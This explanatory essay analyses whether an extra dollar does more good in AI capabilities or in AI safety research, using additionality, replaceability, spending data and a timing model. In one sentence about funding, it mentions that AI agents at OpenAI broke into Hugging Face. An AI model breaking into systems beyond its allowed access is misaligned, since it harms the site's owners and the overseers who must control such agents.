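# What an Extra Dollar Does in AI: Capabilities Versus Safety Research When Markets Already Fund Development

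## What does an extra dollar change that would not have happened anyway?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two parts. Capabilities research uses labor and computing power to make AI systems able to do more, such as write better software or read medical scans. Safety research tries to make those systems less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment research, which aims to make a system pursue what its developers intend. Donors, governments, investors and job-seeking researchers have to choose which to support, and their choice depends on what one more dollar or person would change, given what others already do.

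A simple argument favours funding safety. Companies already put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into more capable AI because they expect to sell the results. If a donor gives one of them another million for the same purpose, the money pays for something the company would have bought anyway. Safety is different because no company collects its full value. When a swindler uses an AI system to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner bears the loss and the developer may never hear of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private firms have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Some useful safety work therefore won't happen unless a donor pays for it.

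The argument depends on the word "full", because companies do earn something from safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that scholars of product safety generally accept that market forces push firms to make safe products. The incentive weakens when customers cannot judge how safe a product is, or when the harm falls on people who are not customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also finds mixed incentives, using a mathematical model of an AI supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, while the provider may spend too little because it does not receive all the surplus its safety spending creates. Some safety dollars therefore duplicate what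 companies had their own reasons to do, and the simple argument holds only for the rest.

### The economic terms

An action's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). *Just what is making a difference*, a post by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which has since marked it as out of date, illustrates the idea with a car accident. Paramedics are about to treat an injured woman. A relative who took over from them would do a lot of visible work but change very little, or make things worse.

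The marginal effect of a dollar is what the next dollar adds to existing spending. The average effect is the total effect divided by the number of dollars spent. In a house with ten smoke alarms, the first provides most of the benefit and the tenth almost none, though the average benefit per alarm may still be substantial. Similarly, AI research could have a large average effect per dollar even if the next dollar achieves little.

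Additionality is the share of the funded work that nobody would otherwise have done. If a town gives away gym memberships and half the recipients would have joined anyway, additionality is 50%. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging spending proposals, calls the other half "deadweight". In one of its examples, which is close to the AI case, a scheme to expand an industry has to show growth beyond the market trend. The *Green Book* also warns that "business as usual" does not mean doing nothing, since people and organisations will keep pursuing their own aims. For AI, then, the right baseline is what the companies will do next year without the extra money, which may be much more than they do today.

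Crowding out happens when one person's spending causes others to spend less, as when grandparents start helping with a student's rent and the parents send less. Crowding in happens when it causes others to spend more, as when one household spends money on its front garden and the neighbours do the same. A grant can have either effect, and some critics of safety philanthropy think that AI companies spend less on safety when donors fund it.

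Research has an externality when some of its costs or benefits fall on people other than those who decide to do it. A published safety method, for example, benefits rival companies that adopt it for free. It is also a public good, because one company's use does not reduce it and others cannot easily be excluded from using it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues on these grounds that the market probably undersupplies exploratory safety research, since the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to others. But capabilities research also benefits others, so this argument alone does not favour safety research.

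### The formula

Three quantities multiply together:

**impact per dollar = additionality × output per additional dollar × social value of that output**

Additionality is a fraction, though it can exceed 1 if the money attracts more funding. Output per additional dollar is what the new work yields, such as how many days earlier a capability arrives or how much the chance of a disaster falls. Social value converts a unit of output into money, counting the gains and losses of everyone affected. Multiplying the three gives dollars of benefit per dollar spent.

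Calling a field neglected mainly means that its additionality is high. It may also mean that the easy projects have not been done yet, which would raise the output term. Neglect does not indicate how much a result is worth. The numbers below are invented, and "result" means one usable piece of research.

| Invented case | Additionality | Results per additional $1 million | Social value per result | Impact per dollar |
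|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 0.05 | 4 | $10 million | $2.00 |
| Safety, minor harm | 0.80 | 0.5 | $3 million | $1.20 |
| Safety, severe harm | 0.80 | 0.5 | $40 million | $16.00 |

In all three rows, companies would have done 95% of the capabilities work anyway, and a safety dollar adds sixteen times as much new work as a capabilities dollar. Yet if the safety work only reduces a minor harm, a capabilities dollar still produces more value, $2.00 compared with $1.20. This is because a million dollars of work that would not have happened otherwise produces $40 million of value in capabilities and $1.5 million in safety, a ratio of almost 27 to 1, which outweighs safety's sixteenfold advantage. If the safety work prevents a severe harm, that ratio falls to 2 to 1, and a safety dollar produces eight times as much value as a capabilities dollar. A donor who knows only that safety is neglected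 can't tell which case applies.

Social value can also be negative. If faster capabilities do more harm than good, and each result in the top row costs society $10 million, then the capabilities dollar does $2.00 of damage. Low additionality keeps the damage small but cannot turn it into a benefit.

The short formula also leaves out where displaced money goes. Suppose a donor gives a company $1 million for safety, and the company responds by moving $400,000 of its own safety budget into computing power for bigger models. The additionality of the safety work is 0.6, but the gift has also funded $400,000 of capabilities work. A complete account adds a second product for the capabilities work, with its own output and social value, and that product may well be negative.

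Additionality, output and social value each require different evidence. Additionality depends on how much money already goes to capabilities and to safety, and on which capabilities the market would leave undeveloped. For safety, it also depends on why firms spend too little and on which kinds of work, how racing changes their budgets, and whether they cut their own safety work when others fund it. For capabilities, output is how much sooner AI arrives because of an extra dollar. For safety, it is how much risk an extra dollar removes, corrected for any effect the research has in speeding up capabilities. The social value of speed depends on whether the market develops AI too slowly or too fast, and the social value of safety depends on how bad the avoided harms would have been.

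### Four meanings of "anyway"

"It would happen anyway" can be a claim about whether something happens, when it happens, who does it, or what form it takes. In debates about AI, people often establish one of these and assume the rest.

The evidence on whether someone else would have done the work anyway comes mostly from older sciences. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews studies of how often two teams hit on the same idea. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that a rival gets there first on about 2.5% of projects, and an unusually complete record of protein structures gives 2.9%. Clancy roughly estimates that if a dropped idea has a constant 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else, it has a 54–67% chance of still being unpublished after twenty years. Clancy notes that the constant rate is an assumption. These rates are also averages, and independent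 discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. A more capable commercial model is a clear example of such an idea, whereas a safety technique with no obvious customer is probably more like the ordinary paper that nobody else gets round to writing.

Effects on timing are easier to measure at the frontier of AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines many tests into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Had one of those leaders never released its model, a rival would presumably have reached the same level some weeks later. The true delay could be longer, because companies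 learn from each other's releases and hurry when a competitor pulls ahead, and the index can't show how the race would have gone without one of its leaders. Still, the figures suggest that a single company mostly affects when the frontier advances. A few weeks' delay can matter a lot, because it affects everyone who would have gained from the model or been harmed by it. Timing is also the main concern of supporters of differential technological development, who want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones.

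Every model at the frontier of the same index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies might reach the same capabilities within a year or so, or later if they depend on American advances, but they would be developing them under a different government's laws.

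A new capability can be released in a closed model or in an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the most capable open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A company can monitor how people use a closed model and can withdraw it, but it can do neither with copies of an open-weight model that other people already hold. So a capability that one firm keeps behind its own safeguards may still appear without them a few months later.

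In an invented case, an outside group builds a test that reveals whether an AI model can break into computer networks. AI companies would surely have built one eventually, because break-ins drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so the group is completely replaceable in the *whether* sense. But the companies would have waited for the first serious break-in and then kept their test private. The group's test arrives a year earlier, comes from people with no product to sell, and is open to every small developer. Additionality is therefore zero for "a test exists at some point" and one for "a public test exists this year." Both figures are correct, but the last term of the formula has to match the description. Anyone who claims full additionality for the public test this year may count only the value of the head start and the openness, since the companies would have supplied the rest.

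### Who chooses, and who would take their place

For a person choosing a job, this is a question of replaceability, which the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, defines as how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly less able colleague would save nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. He thinks a donor is in a stronger position, because funding the charity means it hires more people, while working there only changes who does the job.

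In the ten-and-nine example, 90% of the worker's benefit would have happened anyway, but when MacAskill estimates the effect for a typical graduate, he assumes only half would. The share that the worker adds is five times larger under the second assumption, and neither figure comes from a measurement. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) partly backs away from the charity's early use of the argument. It notes that a post may stay empty if the first choice declines, that employers often find their top candidate much better than the next, and that whatever the runner-up does instead also counts. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already made the last point, arguing that comparing a worker only with her replacement is too simple because each person who moves displaces another, and the effects of every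 move count. For AI, this means that hiring a safety researcher adds nearly a whole person to the field if the runner-up joins another safety team, but much less if the runner-up goes back to building products.

People who have doubts about a job may also be drawn to this argument. MacAskill applies it to an engineer at a petrochemical company who, by refusing the job, would only let someone else take it. The same reasoning would cover a researcher who joins a capabilities team while worrying about where its work leads. 80,000 Hours objects that people usually don't know how replaceable they are, and that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." It adds that under most non-consequentialist moral theories, which do not judge acts by results alone, it is wrong to harm someone even if another person would have done so. The empirical half of that objection seems right for AI research, where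 the best candidates are scarce and employers compete hard for them.

A donation's effect depends on whether the money would have gone to charity anyway and whether someone else would have funded the project. 80,000 Hours calls donations "not at all replaceable" because few people give away 30% or more of their income, so the money would probably not have gone to charity otherwise. That may well be true, but a different donor or an AI company might still have paid for the project. A donor to safety research therefore does best to look for work that companies have little reason to take up. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published and identified three such areas, including the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other. Their list is two years old, and company incentives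 may have shifted since.

An investor usually has the least effect. Someone who buys shares in a popular AI company mostly replaces another buyer who would have paid nearly the same price, and the company's plans change only if the extra demand lets it raise more money or raise it more cheaply. But when every other investor has turned down a start-up, one investor may decide whether the work happens at all.

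A government has to consider its own alternatives as well as everyone else's. The *Green Book* requires officials to explain why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the aim themselves, so officials need evidence of additionality. It covers regulations as well as grants, so the alternatives to a safety grant include a rule that would make companies pay for the same work. The guidance also defines social value as value to UK residents. A safety method that protects people worldwide would therefore score lower in a British appraisal than in one by a donor who counts benefits to everyone, even if the government and the donor agreed on additionality and output.

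## How much money goes to AI capabilities, and how much to safety?

Additionality depends on what other people already fund. On the capabilities side, the largest figures are the capital expenditure reported by Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta, four American companies that build data centres on a huge scale. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from about $640 billion in January's plans. Their third-quarter spending passed $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

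| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent, January to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $175.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $106 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $83.1 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $496.7 billion |

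The plans are from Fitzgerald, and the last column is from a Turkish tally, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald's nine-month total is higher, at more than $515 billion, probably because only some capex figures include leased equipment.

Capex is a poor measure of capabilities research. Most of the third-quarter money went to chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. But the same servers can be used both to train new models and to answer customers' questions, and some of the money goes to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The four-company total also omits other big spenders such as SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI and has budgeted $88.1 billion of investment for 2026.

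### Research and serving customers

AI developers' accounts give a closer measure of research spending. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports on OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) breaks the spending down. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, up from $7.81 billion a year earlier, and made up about 56% of the total. The cost of revenue, which is largely the cost of running models for users, was $7.5 billion, or 22%, and sales and marketing took most of the rest. OpenAI spent considerably more on research and development than the $13.07 billion it received in revenue.

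Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 before listing on the stock market. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of the computing bill went on serving paying customers and at most another 7% on free access to Claude. That leaves at least 66%, or $5.93 billion, for training, research and internal use. The same method gives about 52% for the first half of 2025, so this share grew even as revenue rose fourteenfold. Tom's Hardware also puts the computing contracts Anthropic has signed at roughly $800 billion, with most of them running into the 2030s.

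At these two companies, between half and two-thirds of the money goes to research. Both figures are rough, because Anthropic's includes its employees' everyday use of Claude and OpenAI's includes salaries as well as computing. Both also combine safety research with capabilities research.

Adding the developers' bills to the capex total would count some machines twice. When Google buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the purchase shows up in Google's capex and the rent in Anthropic's costs. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of OpenAI's 2025 research spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic. Amazon and Google are also investors in the company.

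### Money for safety

Nobody keeps comparable accounts for safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) The post gives no source for this figure, and its pseudonymous author says AI helped write it. The title's claim comes from comparing the figure with the economist Charles Jones's estimate that the United States alone should spend at least $290 billion a year.

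Judging by individual budgets, the world total of $100 million seems to be too low or to leave out governments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported funding of £66 million a year, or about $85 million. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until that November, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Together these come to about $125 million, although the two figures are for slightly different years.

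Other public money comes in smaller amounts. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its safety institute, and the US Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American one for 2024. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK institute runs with outside partners, began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. Some of the increase came from OpenAI, so adding up government, charity and company spending could count that money twice.

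Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, set up a $10 million programme in AI safety science in 2025. Coefficient Giving also funded a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Redwood runs on that grant, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for pooling donations, expected to hand out about $20 million in its first round, according to the blogger thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

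The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could outspend all of these. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", without saying how much each would get or by when. If it spent a tenth of the money on safety research over ten years, that would be $250 million a year, two and a half times the estimate for the whole world in 2024. If nearly all of the money went to medicine, total safety spending would barely change.

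Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers donations to all causes, not just AI safety. Stan stresses that it is a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed, but OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

Safety funding also depends increasingly on the financial success of the companies it is meant to check. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the main safety funders have much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance might be above 10%. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be much less valuable if AI had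 stalled. That is plausible if the crash stops progress, but less so if it only bankrupts the donors while development continues elsewhere.

### What developers spend on safety themselves

No leading developer appears to publish an annual safety budget. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of Anthropic's costs has separate figures for customers, free users and research, but none for safety. Outsiders therefore have to rely on counts of people working on safety and papers about it.

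*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. McAleese counted organisation by organisation, including the safety teams at the big developers, so he will have missed academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. That is nearly five times McAleese's count for the entire field a year earlier.

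Staff numbers inside a company can also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 in a few months. This is his own count, and it excludes people who worked on more ordinary kinds of safety.

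The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that safety made up about 2% of AI research papers between 2017 and 2022. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 1–3%. Safety's share of the total effort is probably lower than its share of papers. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities work secret and fewer reasons to hide safety methods. Counting papers also gives one by two graduate students the same weight as one that needed $10 million of computing.

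### What counts as safety

All of these figures depend on how the person counting defines safety, and even careful groups change what they include. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A grant to reduce racial bias in a hiring tool would fall within the scope of the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

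Inside a company, spending on content filters, security, evaluations and alignment is hard to classify because it can serve both safety and commercial goals. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent could prevent a catastrophe, while a very similar filter that stops it from swearing at a bank's customers mostly protects a contract. Guards and encryption keep dangerous models away from criminals and valuable ones away from competitors. An evaluation that measures how well a model can hack is a safety test, but the developer's engineers can also use the result to see where the model is still weak. Alignment is especially hard to classify because a model that reliably does what its developer intends is both safer and much easier to sell.

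One way to sort these cases is by who would bear the harm. Commercially motivated safety work pays for itself through better products, a better reputation or fewer lawsuits. Tail-risk safety work aims to prevent rare, very large harms that would fall mostly on people outside the firm. A donor who wants to fund what companies neglect cares mostly about the second kind, so the narrow definition is usually the right one for that donor. But many projects do both kinds of work, and a company asked for its safety budget has good reason to use a broad definition. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the responsible development of advanced AI as part of the company's legal purpose, which, taken literally, could make its entire budget a safety budget.

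### The ratio

The table below uses 2024, the only year for which anyone offers a worldwide total for safety spending. The narrow definition counts only that $100 million. The broad definition adds about $100 million for the British, American and Canadian institutes, plus an assumed 10% of OpenAI's research budget for safety of all kinds, including filters and security. No outsider knows the real share, so the 10% is invented. The capex figure comes from Fitzgerald, who says the four companies' $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

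| Capabilities spending counted, 2024 | Ratio to narrow safety ($0.1 billion) | Ratio to broad safety ($0.98 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research and development, $7.81 billion | 78 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Capex of the four companies, about $250 billion | 2,500 to 1 | 255 to 1 |

In the top right cell, OpenAI's assumed $0.78 billion of safety work moves from capabilities to safety, which leaves $7.03 billion for capabilities research and $0.98 billion for safety, a ratio of about 7 to 1. If OpenAI's true safety share was 2%, the ratio would be 21 to 1.

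The ratio of capabilities to safety spending in the same year can be 7 to 1 or 2,500 to 1, depending on which figures are used. The choice of capabilities figure matters even more than the definition of safety. Switching from OpenAI's research budget to capex multiplies the narrow ratio by 32, while switching from broad to narrow safety multiplies the research ratio by 11. Capex includes chips that serve customers, so it is a poor comparison for research grants, though people who want safety to look neglected tend to quote it. The top row compares research with research, which makes it more useful for someone choosing between two projects. But it counts only one developer, so the narrow ratio for the whole industry must have been well above 78 to 1.

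The gap has probably widened since. Planned capex for 2026 is nearly three times the 2024 figure, and OpenAI's research spending grew almost two and a half times in 2025. Safety funding would have had to grow as fast to keep the ratios the same, and nobody has published a total showing whether it did.

### Targets and delivery

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited about half a dozen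 unnamed people who said that the team never received close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Even if kept in full, the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power at a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's total computing power had grown two and a half times a year, as its research spending did from 2024 to 2025, 20% of the mid-2023 amount would have been 8% of the total a year later and about 3% after two years. OpenAI also never explained publicly how it would measure the share, so outsiders could not have checked it even if the team had survived.

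Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. For OpenAI in 2025, that would have meant about $6.4 billion, or 64 times the estimate for the whole world in 2024. For Anthropic, it would have meant about $2 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. No developer has published accounts that show how close it is to a third. A company might claim to be quite close if it counted its filters, security and much of its alignment work, but almost certainly could not if it counted only tail-risk work. A target like this needs an agreed definition and an auditor, or companies will meet it by relabelling what they already do.

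### Averages and the next dollar

These ratios are averages, so they are little help in estimating the effect of the next dollar. For capabilities, cash reserves and supply limits are better evidence that an extra dollar would add little. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, as thezvi notes. It also told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. Another million dollars donated to Anthropic for bigger models would therefore add to cash that it cannot yet turn into chips. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity, and more money would not quickly fix that delay.

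By contrast, the big four companies that build the data centres spent almost exactly what their operations brought in during the first nine months of 2026, $496.7 billion against $498 billion. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, while a year earlier they had a surplus of $36.4 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares and plan to raise $85 billion and $95 billion from investors, respectively. Once a company depends on outside money, the cost of raising it starts to affect how much the company builds. An investor's dollar may therefore have slightly more effect than it did in 2025, although any one investor's money is still tiny beside these sums.

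A small safety total doesn't show that good projects are waiting for money. Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, says it is often very hard to tell how much more funding an organisation could use, and that many of the most effective grants are small. His platform therefore asks each evaluator to draw a curve for every applicant, showing how the value of additional money changes as the grant grows. Funders then take turns giving to the applicant for whom their curves show the next dollar is most valuable. Two safety groups with the same budget and record can have very different curves. Another million dollars would do a great deal for a group that is turning away good researchers because it cannot pay them, but very little for one whose funded posts have been empty for months.

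## How much sooner does AI arrive when someone adds money to capabilities?

Buying shares in an AI company usually gives the company no cash, because most shares change hands between investors. Someone who buys $1 million of Alphabet stock on the exchange pays the previous owner, not Alphabet. Newly issued shares, loans and grants do give a company cash. The company has to repay a loan with interest, while buyers of new shares get part of its future profits and a grant-maker gets no financial return.

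Buying existing shares can still help the company by lowering its cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for their money. The extra demand pushes the share price up a little. At a higher price, the company can issue fewer new shares to raise the same sum, buy another company or pay its staff in stock. Lenders may also accept a lower interest rate, because a company with valuable shares can raise more money by selling new ones if it needs to pay its debts.

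In a hypothetical case, a company worth $2 trillion is about to sell a fixed number of new shares for about $100 billion. An investor buys $1 million of its existing shares, which raises the company's total value by $1 million, or one part in two million. If the price stays up until the sale, the company receives one two-millionth more for its new shares, or $50,000. That is five cents for each dollar the investor spent, and only some of it will go to research. The figure would be higher if share prices responded more strongly to demand, and close to zero if other investors sold as soon as the price rose above what they thought the company was worth.

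People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether it is ethical to own shares in Google or the chip designer Nvidia. Defenders have argued that Google and Microsoft have so much cash that they will spend the same on AI regardless of their share price, and that Nvidia already sells as many chips as it can get made. In 2026, critics replied that even the richest technology companies were now borrowing heavily to build data centres, which makes what they build depend more on their share price.

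The critics are right that buying shares speeds up AI, given how much Alphabet and Meta now plan to raise from investors. But one person's purchase still has a tiny effect, and the older defence of buying shares mostly holds for Nvidia, since a higher share price does not quickly give it more factory capacity.

Some people accept this argument but still buy the shares, planning to donate the profits to AI safety. In the example above, if the shares return one percentage point more than another investment, the investor has an extra $10,000 to donate, while the company has gained $50,000. To offset the harm, each donated dollar has to do five times as much good as each dollar the company gained does harm. If the shares return ten points more, each donated dollar has to do only half as much good as each of the company's dollars does harm. The plan therefore depends on AI shares continuing to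 beat the market, which nobody can count on. It also depends on how the company uses its gain, because money spent on lobbying against regulation could do more harm than the same amount spent on chips.

### When chips and power are scarce

Even when money reaches a developer, it speeds up research only if it buys something useful. An AI data centre can't run without processors, fast memory, a building and a lot of electricity. Chip factories and power lines take years to build. Until they are ready, developers with extra money compete for a nearly fixed supply, and part of that money only raises prices.

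How much of the extra spending goes into higher prices depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the quantity on sale rises when the price rises by 1%. Because spending is price times quantity, if all buyers together spend 1% more, the quantity they get rises by about η/(1 + η) percent, where η is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, half of the extra spending buys more chips and half goes into higher prices. With an elasticity of one third, only a quarter buys more chips. With an elasticity of zero, all of it goes into higher prices.

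When the total supply of chips is fixed, a developer that receives extra money can get more of them only by outbidding another buyer. If that buyer is an AI company with equally good researchers, the work moves from one company to the other, and new capabilities arrive at about the same time as they would have otherwise. If the buyer is a weather service or a maker of games consoles, it gets fewer chips and AI research grows. Extra money can therefore have a large effect on which company leads but very little effect on how fast the whole field advances.

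A few people have suggested slowing AI down by hoarding scarce metals that chipmakers use, such as gallium and germanium. Producers extract these mostly as by-products of other metals, so a higher price brings little extra supply. The idea is sound in principle, but a hoarder would need to buy a large part of world production, and chipmakers would look for substitutes.

Over several years, high prices also pay for new factories and power plants. A dollar spent in 2026 may therefore do little for the models of 2027 but more for those of 2030, if manufacturers expect demand to last long enough to justify building.

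### Does public research money displace private money?

Economists have studied a similar question for decades, namely whether companies cut their own research and development (R&D) when a government pays for some. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies, mostly of government contracts and grants to manufacturers. The careful studies leaned towards crowding in, meaning that companies spent more when the government did. But this was an unweighted reading of about thirty very different studies, and the review calls the overall findings ambivalent.

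One difficulty is that governments don't hand out research money at random. If officials favour industries where discoveries look likely, companies will increase their research there for the same reason. Public and private spending then rise together even if neither affects the other.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, got around this problem by using defence spending. Wars, elections and terrorist attacks change a country's military research budget for reasons that have little to do with any industry's commercial prospects. When the United States raised its budget after the attacks of September 2001, much more of the money went to aerospace than to textiles, because aerospace depends more on the military. The researchers predicted each industry's defence research from the national total and the industry's fixed share of it, and used only the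 predicted changes to estimate the effect on private research spending a year later. They did this for 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and ran a similar analysis on French firms from 1980 to 2015.

Both sets of data showed crowding in, meaning that public research funding increased private research spending. A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to increase their own by 5–6%. In American aerospace, $3.03 billion of defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.95 billion of private research, or 64 cents for each public dollar. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. For example, more American public funding for chemicals research led to more private chemicals research in Germany.

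Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons why public money might have this effect. It can pay for a laboratory that a company then uses for its own projects, produce knowledge that other companies build on, and help companies that cannot borrow. The leading AI developers already have laboratories and can raise tens of billions of dollars, so the first and third reasons apply only weakly to them. Those reasons might apply better to a university group or a start-up with no access to large computers.

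The percentages also shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because the estimate comes from industries where the government is a large funder, and it isn't a large funder of AI. If a government spent $2 billion on AI research and companies spent $200 billion, a 10% increase in public money would cost $200 million. If companies responded by spending 5.2% more, that would be $10.4 billion, or $52 for each public dollar, which is more than any plausible grant programme would generate.

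David and colleagues point out that even when a study correctly finds crowding in, the funding may still displace other research, because most studies measure spending and not the research it buys. In a simple example, companies employ all 1,000 qualified engineers at $1 million a year each. A government then offers $100 million for research that needs the same people. If nobody new can be trained in time, pay rises to $1.1 million. Companies still spend $1 billion, so a study of spending finds no crowding out, but they now employ 909 engineers and the government has the other 91. The total amount of research hasn't changed. A similar effect seems likely in AI, where experienced researchers are scarce.

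A large increase in research spending can also have a small effect on output. American spending on defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points, holding taxes constant.

### How much time does extra computing power save?

Once the money has bought additional research, it still has to bring a capability forward. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives an equation for the date of arrival as part of a larger model of racing developers. The model follows a developer from the point where its AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index F rises from 0 to 1 between these milestones, at a speed of

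**φ(F) × (xK)^ε**

Here K is the developer's total computing power and x is the share it uses for capabilities research. φ(F) is how productive research is when AI has reached level F, which matters because better models help with the research. The exponent ε, the research elasticity, sets how quickly returns diminish. Gan assumes it is 0.5, so four times as much research computing only doubles the speed. He also assumes K doubles every six months, whatever share goes to research.

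To find the arrival date, divide the speed by φ(F). What remains is (xK)^ε, which can be thought of as research effort. Getting from 0 to 1 takes the same total effort for every choice of x, so a developer that does less each month has to continue for longer. Adding up the effort over time and comparing it with a reference case gives

**e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)**

T is the number of months until AI arrives, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research effort. Under these assumptions, effort doubles every twelve months, so e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12). In the reference case, the developer uses half of its computing for research (x₀ = 50%) and AI arrives after 18 months (T₀ = 18).

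If the research share is halved to 25%, the ratio x₀/x is 2, and its square root is 1.41. The last bracket is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83. The right-hand side is therefore 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, and 2^(T/12) equals 3.59 when T is 22.1 months. Halving research computing delays arrival by only 4.1 months.

The delay is so short for two reasons. First, because of diminishing returns, halving computing power slows research by 29%, not 50%. If computing power didn't grow, that slowdown would make development take 25.5 months. Second, computing power does keep growing, so a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage, which saves 3.4 of those months.

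The same equation works for small increases. If a developer has 1% more research computing throughout the period, x₀/x becomes 1/1.01 and T falls by 0.056 months, or about 1.7 days.

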